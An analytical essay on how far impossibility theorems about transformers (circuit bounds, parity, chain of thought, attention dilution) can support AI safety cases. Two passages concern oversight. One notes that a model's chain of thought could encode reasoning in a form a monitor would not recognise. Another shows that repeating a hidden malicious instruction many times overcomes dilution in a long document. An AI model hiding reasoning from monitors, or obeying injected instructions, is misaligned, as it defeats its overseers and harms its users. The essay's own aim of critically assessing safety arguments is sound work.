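# How much weight impossibility theorems about neural architectures deserve in safety arguments

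## What the theorems say and how safety arguments use them

An impossibility theorem about a neural architecture is a mathematical proof that no network of a certain design can perform a certain task under stated conditions. Many recent such theorems concern the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They come from theoretical computer science and were not originally motivated by safety. In their 2023 survey of the field, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues hoped such research would lead to new transformer variants, predictions of failure and insight into the complexity of human language. People who argue about the risks of AI have since used the theorems in safety arguments, which are chains of premises and evidence intended to show that a system's risk is or is not acceptable.

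### How a transformer works

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, with each layer taking in and putting out one vector per position. The number of layers is the same regardless of the input's length.

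Attention moves information between positions. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the layer computes, for a given position, a score for each position it might draw on. It then converts the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights with the softmax function, which gives position j the weight exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). The weights are positive and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of the positions' contents. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the result comes mostly from the first position. Each layer computes several such averages, called heads, in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

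A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one next token. The system appends that token to the input and runs the network again until the text is complete. A single pass has a fixed depth, but the loop can run for as long as there is room for text. If the model writes intermediate text before it answers, a practice called chain of thought, later passes can build on results that earlier passes wrote down. Kolaitis and Sengupta report theorems showing that a single pass can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. With enough intermediate tokens (a number polynomial in the input length) and a slightly idealized form of attention, the same design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Theorists believe this class is much larger than the shallow-circuit class.

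### The anatomy of an impossibility theorem

A typical theorem concerns how a class of transformers performs a task on inputs of all lengths. It states that for every transformer in the class, there is some length, and some input of that length, on which the transformer gives the wrong answer. That length may depend on the transformer, so a larger network may fail only on longer inputs. Unless the proof gives a specific length, we can't tell from the theorem where the failures begin.

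The simplest example uses a lookup table instead of a neural network. The table is a finite list of strings of 0s and 1s with the correct answer beside each, and the task is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. No such table can handle inputs of every length, because a finite table has a longest entry and any longer string is missing from it. The proof is complete, but for many purposes the result is irrelevant. A data link that checks the parity of 7-bit characters only ever needs 128 rows. A table for all strings of up to 20 symbols has about two million rows, which fit on a phone. At 300 symbols, however, the table would need more rows than the observable universe has atoms. The theorem is true at each of these lengths, but whether it matters depends on how fast the table has to grow, which the theorem doesn't specify.

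Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that if people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before they judge whether they are talking to a mind, a finite table could hold a suitable reply to every possible history of the conversation. The table would be too large to fit in the universe. Anyone who wants to show that a machine cannot converse like a person therefore has to argue about the resources it would need.

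According to Strobl and colleagues, theorists consider inputs of every length because a maximum length would make every task finite, which would erase the distinctions between easy and hard tasks. They add that practical limits keep growing, and that some of the predicted failures appear at modest lengths. In one set of experiments, transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't justify reading the results literally. For example, transformers rescale their vectors by dividing by a measure of spread, and engineers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Strobl and colleagues know of no implementation that leaves it out. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that with such a constant, no transformer of the kind they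 study can recognize any non-constant yes-or-no function with a fixed margin of confidence at every length. Read literally, this would mean that real transformers can't compute any such function. Yet the same researchers trained transformers that reliably learned majority, the task of telling whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

The remaining assumptions, such as those about numerical precision and network size, are easier to overlook. If a network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, it cannot average evenly over a long enough input, because every weight rounds down to zero. Theorists therefore often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, to roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. The choice of precision can change the result. According to *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), fixed-precision transformers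 cannot recognize strings of correctly nested brackets even when the nesting depth is limited, although looser idealizations had implied that they could. Most theorems also hold the number of layers constant while the input grows, so they do not apply if a laboratory uses deeper networks for longer inputs.

The theorems also use a worst-case standard, under which one wrong answer on one contrived input counts as failure. The blog post *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) illustrates the gap between this standard and ordinary cases with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no method does this for all programs, yet a program built only from loops with fixed bounds obviously stops, and most real programs are nearly as easy to check. Proofs about learning have a similar weakness. They typically show that some function in a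 large class is hard to learn, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out, and leave open whether the function of interest is hard. Recent work on parity is an exception because it proves that a specific function is hard to learn.

The theorems still have some value despite these limits. Aaronson lists the standard complaints against complexity theory: it describes only what happens as inputs grow longer, relies on unproved conjectures, studies a narrow type of machine, and considers only worst cases. The last two have become much weaker since the 1980s, as theorists began studying other machines and average-case hardness. Even where the complaints have merit, Aaronson argues that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best approximate theory available should explain why it fails by offering a prediction or a conjecture that could turn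 out false.

Physics has a longer record with such results. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes an impossibility theorem as a contradiction between a goal and a set of assumptions, including the choice of mathematical representation. Logic alone does not determine whether to give up the goal or one of the assumptions. In 1967 Coleman and Mandula proved, under five listed conditions, that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Within a few years three groups had combined them non-trivially, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. They had dropped an unlisted assumption, that symmetries must be represented by an ordinary Lie algebra, a particular algebraic structure. None of their first papers mentioned the theorem. In theorems about transformers, the corresponding assumption is often that the model uses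 a single forward pass.

### What a network can express, what it can learn, and what a system does

Expressivity is what a network could compute under some setting of its weights, and learnability is whether training on finite data finds that setting. If no setting computes a function, no training will produce it, and in this sense Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. But a function that some setting does compute may go unlearned for a long time. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, count about 33 years from the 1989 theorem that neural networks can represent any continuous function to the release of ChatGPT.

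Parity is the clearest example of the gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns. Earlier researchers had found weights with which a transformer computes parity, but training consistently fails to find them. Kövér and colleagues explain this through sensitivity, the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would flip the answer. For parity every change flips the answer, so a string of N symbols has sensitivity N. They proved that, with the small stabilizing constant set to zero, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings once inputs are long enough. The weights that encode parity thus occupy a region of zero volume, so random initialization misses them. In their experiments, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

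A theory's prediction of failure can be correct even if its explanation is wrong. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers could not fit even their training examples for parity, which points to an obstacle in optimization. This matters for safety arguments because a better training method could overcome an optimization obstacle without any change to the architecture, whereas a limit on what the architecture can express would remain until the architecture changed. Expressivity theory can still predict well when its assumptions closely match the network. In the fixed-precision study, small transformers generalized perfectly on every language that the theory predicted they could express, and kept making errors on the others, whatever the learning rate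 or random seed.

A deployed system consists of the network, the loop that feeds its text back in, and often tools such as a search engine or a place to run code. A model that cannot find the parity of a thousand-symbol string in one pass can count through the string in writing, or write a one-line program and have a computer run it. The program runs outside the transformer, so a theorem about transformers does not apply to it.

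### Three uses in safety arguments

Developers support safety claims with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines an inability argument as one holding that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such arguments as the core of safety cases up to that time. They usually rested on capability tests, but the paper notes that in theory they could rest on an understanding of the system. A theorem would be the purest basis of that kind. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a similar category of "intrinsic" arguments, in which internal features such as bounded reasoning limit the risk.

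*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) combines impossibility proofs with an estimate that reasoning reaches a critical depth at 19 to 31 steps, and offers the results as design specifications for trustworthy systems. The range is a 95% prediction interval based on twelve architectures, so it lacks the certainty of the proofs.

*Safety Cases* (2024) requires that a system stay incapable even after fine-tuning, and throughout deployment as it learns or as people modify it. A theorem used to show this would have to apply to the whole system, including its tools, at the input lengths that occur in practice. It would have to show that every route to the harm requires the task it rules out. It would also have to exclude partial success, because an attacker can still do harm with a method that fails in the worst case but works on half of all targets. The 2024 paper on scheming also warns that a highly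 autonomous system could gain new means of acting, such as tools, without the deployer explicitly intending it.

**"The model cannot do it without showing its reasoning."** In this argument, a model may be capable of harm, but the necessary planning is too long for a single forward pass and so must appear in the written chain of thought, where a monitor can catch it. The argument requires a limit on how much the model can compute between one readable step and the next, and evidence that the harmful plan exceeds that limit. It also requires that the text mean what it appears to mean, which no theorem about circuit depth establishes. Even if a theorem proves that intermediate results must pass through tokens, the tokens could carry them in a form no reader would recognize.

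Some safety arguments use impossibility theorems to warn that a kind of model can never be made reliable or safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that controlling AI requires solving sub-problems already proved unsolvable, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects such theorems, including limits on verifying the behaviour of intelligent agents. Later papers go further. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) concludes that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility, and *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) extends its conclusion to any computational approach to AI safety. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a narrower claim. It proves, for several explicit models of how a system combines knowledge, that four desirable properties cannot all hold at once.

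To support a general warning, a theorem must cover every system that anyone might choose to build. Most results of this type prove less. "No method can verify every program" does not imply that there is an important program no method can verify, let alone that every useful program is unverifiable. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* illustrates this with halting. Engineers can choose machines that halt and ignore the rest, although some impossibility theorems do apply to the real world, according to the same essay. The theorem must also use a definition of safety that people need. A proof that perfect safety is impossible does not rule out a system that fails once in a billion uses.

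A flawed proof that a model cannot carry out some attack, or cannot plan one silently, is more dangerous than a flawed proof that safety is unattainable. A developer who accepts the first has a reason to skip the tests and relax the monitoring that would have exposed the flaw, and may learn of it only when the harm occurs. The second tends to push developers toward caution, and anyone who builds a system that meets the supposedly impossible standard publicly refutes it. But it can also delay useful systems, and it can persuade people to abandon safety research that would have worked while others go on building. Physics has a precedent for such abandonment. By Dardashti's account, physicists treated von Neumann's 1932 proof against hidden variables in quantum mechanics as decisive for some thirty years, although Grete Hermann had identified its unjustified assumption by 1935.

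## Proofs about what one pass can compute

Theorists study the forward pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates through which bits travel in one direction. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its only input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes given enough hardware. The comparison is natural because a transformer also does a lot of work in parallel over a small number of stages.

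A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for strings of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved by a particular kind of circuit family. Three classes matter most for transformers, and in all three the size of the circuits grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

- **AC0** contains the problems that such families solve at constant depth with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
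- **TC0** adds majority gates, which put out 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. By padding such a gate with constant inputs, a designer can make it test whether at least k bits are 1, so TC0 circuits can count.
- **NC1** limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input adds only a few levels.

Everything in AC0 is also in TC0, and everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the 1980s that AC0 does not contain majority, so it is strictly smaller than TC0. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Some tasks that are laborious for a person take a TC0 circuit only a few parallel stages. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists multiplying and dividing numbers with polynomially many bits, and computing the product of n such numbers, as problems in TC0.

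### Parity and permutations

The string 1011 has odd parity because it contains three 1s. Without majority gates, the most direct circuit for parity is a lookup table, with one AND gate for each odd string and an OR gate that combines their results. The number of AND gates doubles with every added symbol. Adding levels reduces the number of gates, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that no constant number of levels reduces it to a polynomial in the string's length. Majority gates make a polynomial-size circuit with constant depth possible because they can test how many 1s the string contains. For four symbols, the circuit tests whether the number of 1s is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4. Parity is therefore in TC0 but not in AC0.

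Composing permutations of five objects is harder. Suppose the objects start in the row ABCDE, "swap" exchanges the first two, and "rotate" moves the first to the end. Swap, rotate, swap gives BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. Rotate, swap, swap uses the same instructions but ends in BCDEA. Because order matters, counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough. In the general task, the input is a list of n permutations, each one of 120 possibilities, and the output is the final arrangement.

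An NC1 circuit can do this by merging neighbours. It turns eight permutations into four, then two, then one. A list twice as long needs one more round. Parity is the same task with two objects, where a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them alone. TC0 circuits can also handle three or four objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem with five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that very simple circuits can translate every NC1 problem into it. A TC0 solution would therefore put all of NC1 in TC0. Barrington and colleagues later found, as Chiang recounts, that every problem a machine with a fixed memory can solve in one reading is either complete for NC1 or in a small class inside TC0.

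### Attention that picks a single position

The earliest limits concerned a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head copies the content of the highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted average. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that no such network with a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity for inputs of every length.

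The proof fixes some input symbols so that the attention heads ignore others. Suppose a head gives its highest scores to 1s in certain positions. If an adversary sets one of those positions to 1, the head will attend to it regardless of the symbols in lower-scoring positions, so those symbols no longer affect the head. Hahn used a probabilistic argument to show that an adversary can do this to every head in the first layer at once while fixing only a small share of the input. Each first-layer result then depends on a bounded number of symbols, so the layer can be treated as part of the input, and the same argument applies to the next layer. After the last layer, the network's answer depends on at most c symbols, where c does not grow with the input length, even though, say, 90% of the string is still free to vary. Flipping a free symbol outside those c changes the parity but not the network's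 answer.

This result is stronger than most worst-case theorems because the network does no better than chance across the whole set of strings that share the fixed symbols. It also holds whatever function the network computes at each position. The proof method fails for tasks in which a few symbols can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention transformer can check that a string contains only 1s because one head can search for a 0.

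Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that transformers whose heads each copy from one position can recognize only languages in AC0. Each head adds a bounded amount of information, so the history of any intermediate value fits in a constant times log n bits for an input of n tokens. A lookup table of polynomial size can represent any function of that many bits. With 1,000 tokens, a position takes 10 bits, and a table for every pair of positions has about a million rows. A circuit of depth 3 can implement such a table, and further gates compare the attention scores and select the leftmost position with the highest score. Each layer of the transformer becomes a fixed number of circuit levels, and since the number of layers is constant, so is the total depth. This implies Hahn's result on parity, and also that these networks cannot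 compute majority or check matching brackets.

Real language models use softmax attention, however, and for them Hahn could prove only a weaker result. Changing one symbol other than the last in a string of length n changes the network's final vector by an amount proportional to at most 1/n. As strings get longer, the network's predictions for odd and even strings therefore become more similar, and its confidence falls towards that of a guess. This doesn't rule out correct answers, because a tiny difference in the right direction is enough, and hand-set weights can still compute parity.

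### How numerical precision changes the answer

Averaging lets a transformer compute functions outside AC0, such as majority. To do this, a head can spread its weight evenly over the string, average the 0s and 1s, and compare the result with one half. The lookup-table argument fails here because an average over an arbitrary subset of n positions can take exponentially many values. A circuit that simulates such a head has to add n numbers, which requires gates that can count. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proved a TC0 bound for heads that average over all positions tied for the top score.

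Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the bound to any attention function, softmax included, provided that every number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits. Their simulation of one layer goes as follows:

1. A lookup circuit of depth 3 computes the score of each pair of positions.
2. A threshold circuit adds the n scores to get the total by which softmax divides.
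3. Another lookup circuit of depth 3 weights each position's content by its share.
4. A threshold circuit adds the weighted contents.
5. A last lookup circuit of depth 3 applies the feed-forward network.

If summing n numbers takes depth s, a layer takes depth 9 + 2s and a transformer with D layers takes depth 3 + (9 + 2s)D, which does not depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length. Without that requirement, the bound would be hard to interpret, because a family with an unrelated circuit for every length can have the answers to undecidable problems wired in. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the requirement.

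Chiang showed that a softmax transformer is still inside TC0 when its numbers have polynomially many bits, and so is a network that uses the averaging form of hard attention with exact fractions. The limit therefore isn't caused by rounding, at least up to these levels of precision, which Chiang acknowledges are far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a softmax transformer with a constant number of bits of precision, too few to average evenly over long inputs, can compute only functions in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, so such a transformer cannot compute it at unbounded lengths, and the proof needs no conjecture. At logarithmic precision, the circuit bound does not rule out parity.

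Transformers that use real numbers of unlimited precision can do things no computer program can. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a number between 0 and 1 that no program can compute as a weight. The network then decides whether the share of 1s in a string is below that number, which no program can do for every string. They also proved that such networks have limits. Their proof measures how many inputs a design can label in every possible way by changing its weights. This number grows at most like n⁴ for a transformer, but like n⁵ for functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs. Transformers therefore cannot compute some of those functions, and this proof also needs no conjecture.

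| Attention | Bits per number | Intermediate tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position per head | any | none | inside AC0, so no parity or majority |
| Softmax | constant | none | inside AC0 |
| Softmax | about log n | none | inside TC0, which contains parity |
| Softmax | polynomial in n | none | inside TC0 |
| Softmax | unlimited | none | some undecidable problems, but not every function |
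| Softmax | about log n | unlimited | everything that a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is the standard idealization of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Earlier proofs that transformers can match one assumed both unlimited precision and unlimited intermediate tokens. A 2026 result that Kolaitis and Sengupta cite needs only logarithmic precision, so the extra power comes from the intermediate tokens.

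The third row best describes a single pass of a real model. Real models store each number in a fixed format, often 16 or 32 bits, however long the input, which formally puts them in the second row. But numbering the positions in a context window of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, so at the lengths people use, the precision of the hardware is about the same size as the logarithm of the length. The third row also fits experiments better. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that computed majority even on strings longer than those in training, although the AC0 bound implies that this must fail at some length. A deployed language model runs in a loop, so it is closer to the last row, except that its window is finite. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model which reads its own output violates their setup.

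"Transformers cannot compute parity" comes from the first two rows, and "transformers are in TC0" comes from the third and fourth. Anyone citing these claims in a safety argument is relying on different assumptions for each, and the second claim doesn't support the first. A TC0 bound also doesn't show that a transformer can compute everything in TC0, let alone learn to. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with logarithmic precision can do so only if its vectors may grow wider as the input gets longer.

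### Why the verdict on permutations is conditional

In one pass, a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute only functions in TC0, and composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1. If some transformer could correctly compose sequences of these permutations of every length in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, and therefore that no such transformer exists, but nobody has proved that they differ.

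The same condition applies to many tasks that look more useful. Chiang gives the example of logical formulas such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)". A transformer can check that the brackets match, but deciding whether such a formula is true is complete for NC1, so one pass cannot do it at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems, including deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. That problem is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so ruling it out requires only the assumption that TC0 differs from P. This assumption is safer because P contains NC1 and could differ from TC0 even if NC1 did not.

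The conjecture was still open in the autumn of 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it is not even known whether TC0 equals P, and in October Altabaa and colleagues still treated the difference between TC0 and NC1 as a conjecture. The known limits on TC0 circuits are very weak. The best bounds show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, and the margin shrinks as the depth grows. A circuit that simulates a single attention layer already needs about n² wires. Hahn pointed out that a proof that softmax attention cannot evaluate Boolean formulas perfectly would settle a version of the question that complexity theorists have failed to answer for decades. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that if a transformer learned a problem thought to lie outside TC0 and then generalized perfectly to harder instances, this would be a hint that the conjecture is false.

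Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem may matter little at the input lengths used in practice. Merging neighbouring permutations in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. If each layer of a transformer carried out one round, 20 layers would be enough for about a million permutations, and each extra layer would double that number. A network of constant depth must still fail on long enough inputs. This argument concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, and leaves open whether training would find those weights.

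### A bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, got around the obstacle by using a restriction that circuits do not share. In a decoder, the kind of model that generates text, no position can draw on later ones. Their theorem covers only decoders. They show that a comparable result for encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, would bring the breakthrough in circuit theory that no one has yet achieved.

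The task is a chain of lookups. For example, a prompt might list the phone number of each office, then the office of each employee, then the manager of each department, and finally ask for the phone number of one department's manager. The tables appear in the reverse of the order needed to answer the question, and when the network processes the phone table, it cannot yet use the question. It could still look up every employee's phone number in advance while processing the employee table, because the phone table comes earlier. Chen and colleagues block this shortcut by making each lookup depend on another piece of information that appears only in the question.

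Chen and colleagues prove that the chain is hard by cutting the prompt into blocks and treating each block as a player in a communication game. Each attention layer is one round, in which a player receives messages only from earlier players. The length of these messages is limited because an attention head returns only a few weighted sums. With H heads of dimension d and p bits per number, a player receives at most 2Hdp bits from each earlier player for each of its own tokens. They show by induction that after each round, the later players still cannot tell apart a large set of possible early tables. After the last round, two tables that require different answers have produced the same messages, so the final player must be wrong about one of them.

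Under the theorem, a decoder with L layers cannot perform L successive lookups on a prompt of n tokens if Hdp is at most n^(1/16^L). This holds even if the network can compute any function at each position, so the theorem covers most changes to the design that leave attention in place. A tiny network can do the task with one more layer, and an encoder needs only about log L layers.

The theorem's weakness is its exponent. For a network with 100 heads of dimension 125 and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 200,000. If that network has one layer, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 6 × 10⁸⁴ tokens. With two layers, the prompts must exceed roughly 10¹³⁵⁷ tokens. Failures may well begin on much shorter prompts, but this proof cannot show it. A network with 100 layers also has enough depth for a chain of 99 lookups in a single pass. The result is a real advance in theory because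 it removes the dependence on a conjecture, but nobody could use it to certify that a particular model cannot do something.

Other architectures can face much tighter limits. State-space models read the tokens in order and carry a memory of fixed size. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that for such a model with L layers to compose L + 3 functions, d²p must grow at least in proportion to N/L³, where N is the size of the functions' tables. This bound weakens only with the cube of the number of layers, and it holds even if the model is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. This is because a block of text can affect later tokens only through a summary of d² + d numbers. Attention avoids this bottleneck because each later token can query the block separately. For decoders, *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) reuses the communication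 game of Chen and colleagues to prove a bound for a different task.

### How intermediate text lifts the limit

These bounds all concern a fixed number of layers, but with a chain of thought the sequence of dependent computations grows with the text. For the permutations above, the model can write the arrangement after each instruction, as BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB. Each pass then only has to apply the next instruction to the latest arrangement. For parity, the model can write a running answer after each digit, which for 1011 would be odd, odd, even, odd.

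The same trick can reproduce any computer program, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape while its head moves left or right. A transformer has no tape, so it writes down each step as a token and uses the text as memory. Generating tokens in a loop gives it time to carry out the steps. To learn which symbol is under the head, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the head's current position, finds the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step. Attention is well suited to these operations.

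How much text a problem takes depends on the problem:

- About **log n** tokens do not take a softmax decoder out of its class. It stays in AC0 with constant precision and in TC0 with logarithmic precision.
- A number of tokens **proportional to n** is enough for every function that a computer can calculate in linear time, which includes parity and the composition of permutations. Nothing that takes more than about n² time comes within reach.
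- **Polynomially many** tokens are enough for exactly the problems in P.
- With **no limit** on tokens, the model can do whatever a Turing machine can.

The results for linear and polynomial amounts assume the averaging form of hard attention, a slight idealization of softmax.

For permutations, the claim that writing text lets the model compute more than it can in one pass again depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Chen and colleagues used a lookup task to give the first proof of an advantage for chain of thought that relies on no conjecture. A single-layer decoder can follow a chain of L lookups by writing L intermediate results, while an L-layer decoder that answers immediately needs far greater width on long prompts.

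A task can require far fewer tokens than a number known to be sufficient. A network deep enough to merge 32 permutations in one pass could work through a list of 1,000 by writing about 32 arrangements instead of 1,000. The written record would be correct but would omit most of the steps. How much of a computation must appear in the text therefore depends on how much the layers can do between tokens, and none of these theorems establishes that amount for an actual model.

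## Proofs about long inputs: attention dilution and length generalization

A network with enough layers for a task can still get it wrong on long inputs. One reason is attention dilution, also called dispersion. Softmax gives every token some weight, so as the input grows, the weight spreads over more tokens and each one gets less. The network may also have learned a method that works on every input up to the longest in its training data but fails just beyond that length. Both problems matter for safety arguments, because tests on short inputs are evidence about long ones only if the behaviour carries over.

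### How attention thins out

Suppose that one of n tokens matters to an attention head, that its score exceeds every other score by a margin m, and that the other scores are equal. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so we can set the other scores to 0 and the relevant one to m. Each irrelevant token then adds exp(0) = 1 to the total, and the relevant token's weight is

e^m / (e^m + n − 1).

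For a margin of 10, e^m is about 22,026. The relevant token gets a weight of about 0.96 among 1,000 tokens, 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million. Its score is the same each time, but as the irrelevant tokens multiply, they eventually outweigh it together.

A somewhat larger margin offsets this. The relevant token gets half the weight when e^m equals n − 1, which takes a margin of about 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 13.8 for a million and 20.7 for a billion. Each tenfold increase in length requires only about 2.3 more margin. Dilution is unavoidable only if the scores have an upper limit that stays fixed as n grows.

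*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that the spread between attention scores in ordinary transformers has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the input length n. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward network is continuous, so it maps this region to another bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the bounds of the vectors being averaged. After any fixed number of layers, the vectors and the scores computed from them therefore still lie within bounds that don't depend on n. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token can get a weight above e^δ / n, which falls to zero as n grows.

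Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, state the same fact in terms of entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and log n when all n tokens have equal weight. They prove that for softmax with bounded scores, entropy divided by log n tends to 1 as n grows. In the example with a margin of 10, this ratio is about 0.07 at 1,000 tokens, 0.86 at 100,000 and 0.99 at a million.

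A head can still pass on information about the relevant token when the ratio is near 1. At a million tokens, that token still has 22,026 times the weight of any other. If the contents of the other tokens average out to something predictable, later layers can subtract that average and amplify what remains. But the useful part is only 2% of the head's output, so small variations in the other 98% can obscure it. Veličković and colleagues also proved that dilution eventually forces wrong answers on some inputs.

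The length at which this happens depends on the spread, which Veličković and colleagues measured in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread across heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At best, a head with a spread of 5.7 can put about 7% of its weight on one token among 4,000. The widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7, which could leave half the weight on a single token among 2.6 million and more than a hundred trillion tokens, respectively. These are best cases, since they assume that every other token has the lowest score. The theorem holds for every head, but the length at which it starts to matter varies from a few hundred tokens to far more than anyone will ever feed a model. A head with an average spread may also not need to single out a token, because some heads work by averaging.

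In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, but only 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Dilution is only part of the cause. The researchers drew all items from the same distribution, so a larger set also contains items closer to the largest one, which shrinks the margin. Training also didn't reward a margin wide enough for thousands of items. The experiment is a good warning against assuming that a head which looks sharp on short inputs will stay sharp on long ones, but it doesn't show how a large model trained on long documents behaves.

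*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) draws a broader conclusion, listing softmax crowding among the intrinsic barriers that keep a model's usable context far below its nominal length. It cites the logarithmic growth of the necessary margin as part of the explanation. But logarithmic growth is slow, so a head that needs a margin of 13.8 at a million tokens needs only 20.7 at a billion. Whether trained models reach such margins has to be measured, and retrieval tests on million-token inputs give more direct evidence of this than the theorem does.

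A developer might claim that a model won't act on a malicious instruction hidden in a million-token document because attention will dilute it. They would have to show that no attention head gives the instruction a large enough margin. An attacker can also repeat the instruction. Among a million tokens, a single copy with a margin of 10 gets about 2% of the attention weight, but a hundred copies together get about 69%. Dilution is more useful as a reason for caution, since the same arithmetic applies to a safety instruction that appears once at the start of a very long conversation.

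### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to multiply every score by ln n, where n is the input length. A margin of m becomes m × ln n, and the relevant token's weight becomes n^m / (n^m + n − 1). If m is greater than 1, this weight rises towards 1 as the input grows. At a million tokens, a margin of 1.5 before scaling gives a weight of 0.999, but a margin of 0.5 gives only 0.001, so a head still needs some minimum margin between the relevant token and the rest.

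Scaling magnifies all differences between scores, including mistaken ones. If an irrelevant token has the highest score, scaling shifts attention weight to it. With scaling, a head that should average evenly, for example to count 1s, also needs more nearly equal scores as the input grows. A single scaling rule doesn't suit every head, either. When Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scaling, the learned patterns differed greatly, and a plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly.

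Veličković and colleagues tried a version that sharpens attention according to how spread out it already is. Without retraining, it raised the accuracy of their maximum-finding network from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. Always choosing the top-scoring item would have lowered accuracy, because on large sets the wrong item often has the top score. They got better results when they built the adjustment into Gemma 2B while fine-tuning the model on thirty algorithmic tasks. The adjustment helped on nearly all of them. They describe the method as ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

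An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that has little useful content and collects attention weight when no other token is relevant to a head. Without a sink, the head returns an average of irrelevant tokens. With a sink whose score is 12 points above theirs, the head puts 99% of its weight on the sink at 1,000 tokens and outputs almost nothing. But a sink cannot increase a relevant token's weight, because it adds a term to the softmax denominator. The token with a margin of 10, which had 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, has only 12% once this sink is present. The sink's own weight is also diluted as the input grows, falling to 14% at a million tokens.

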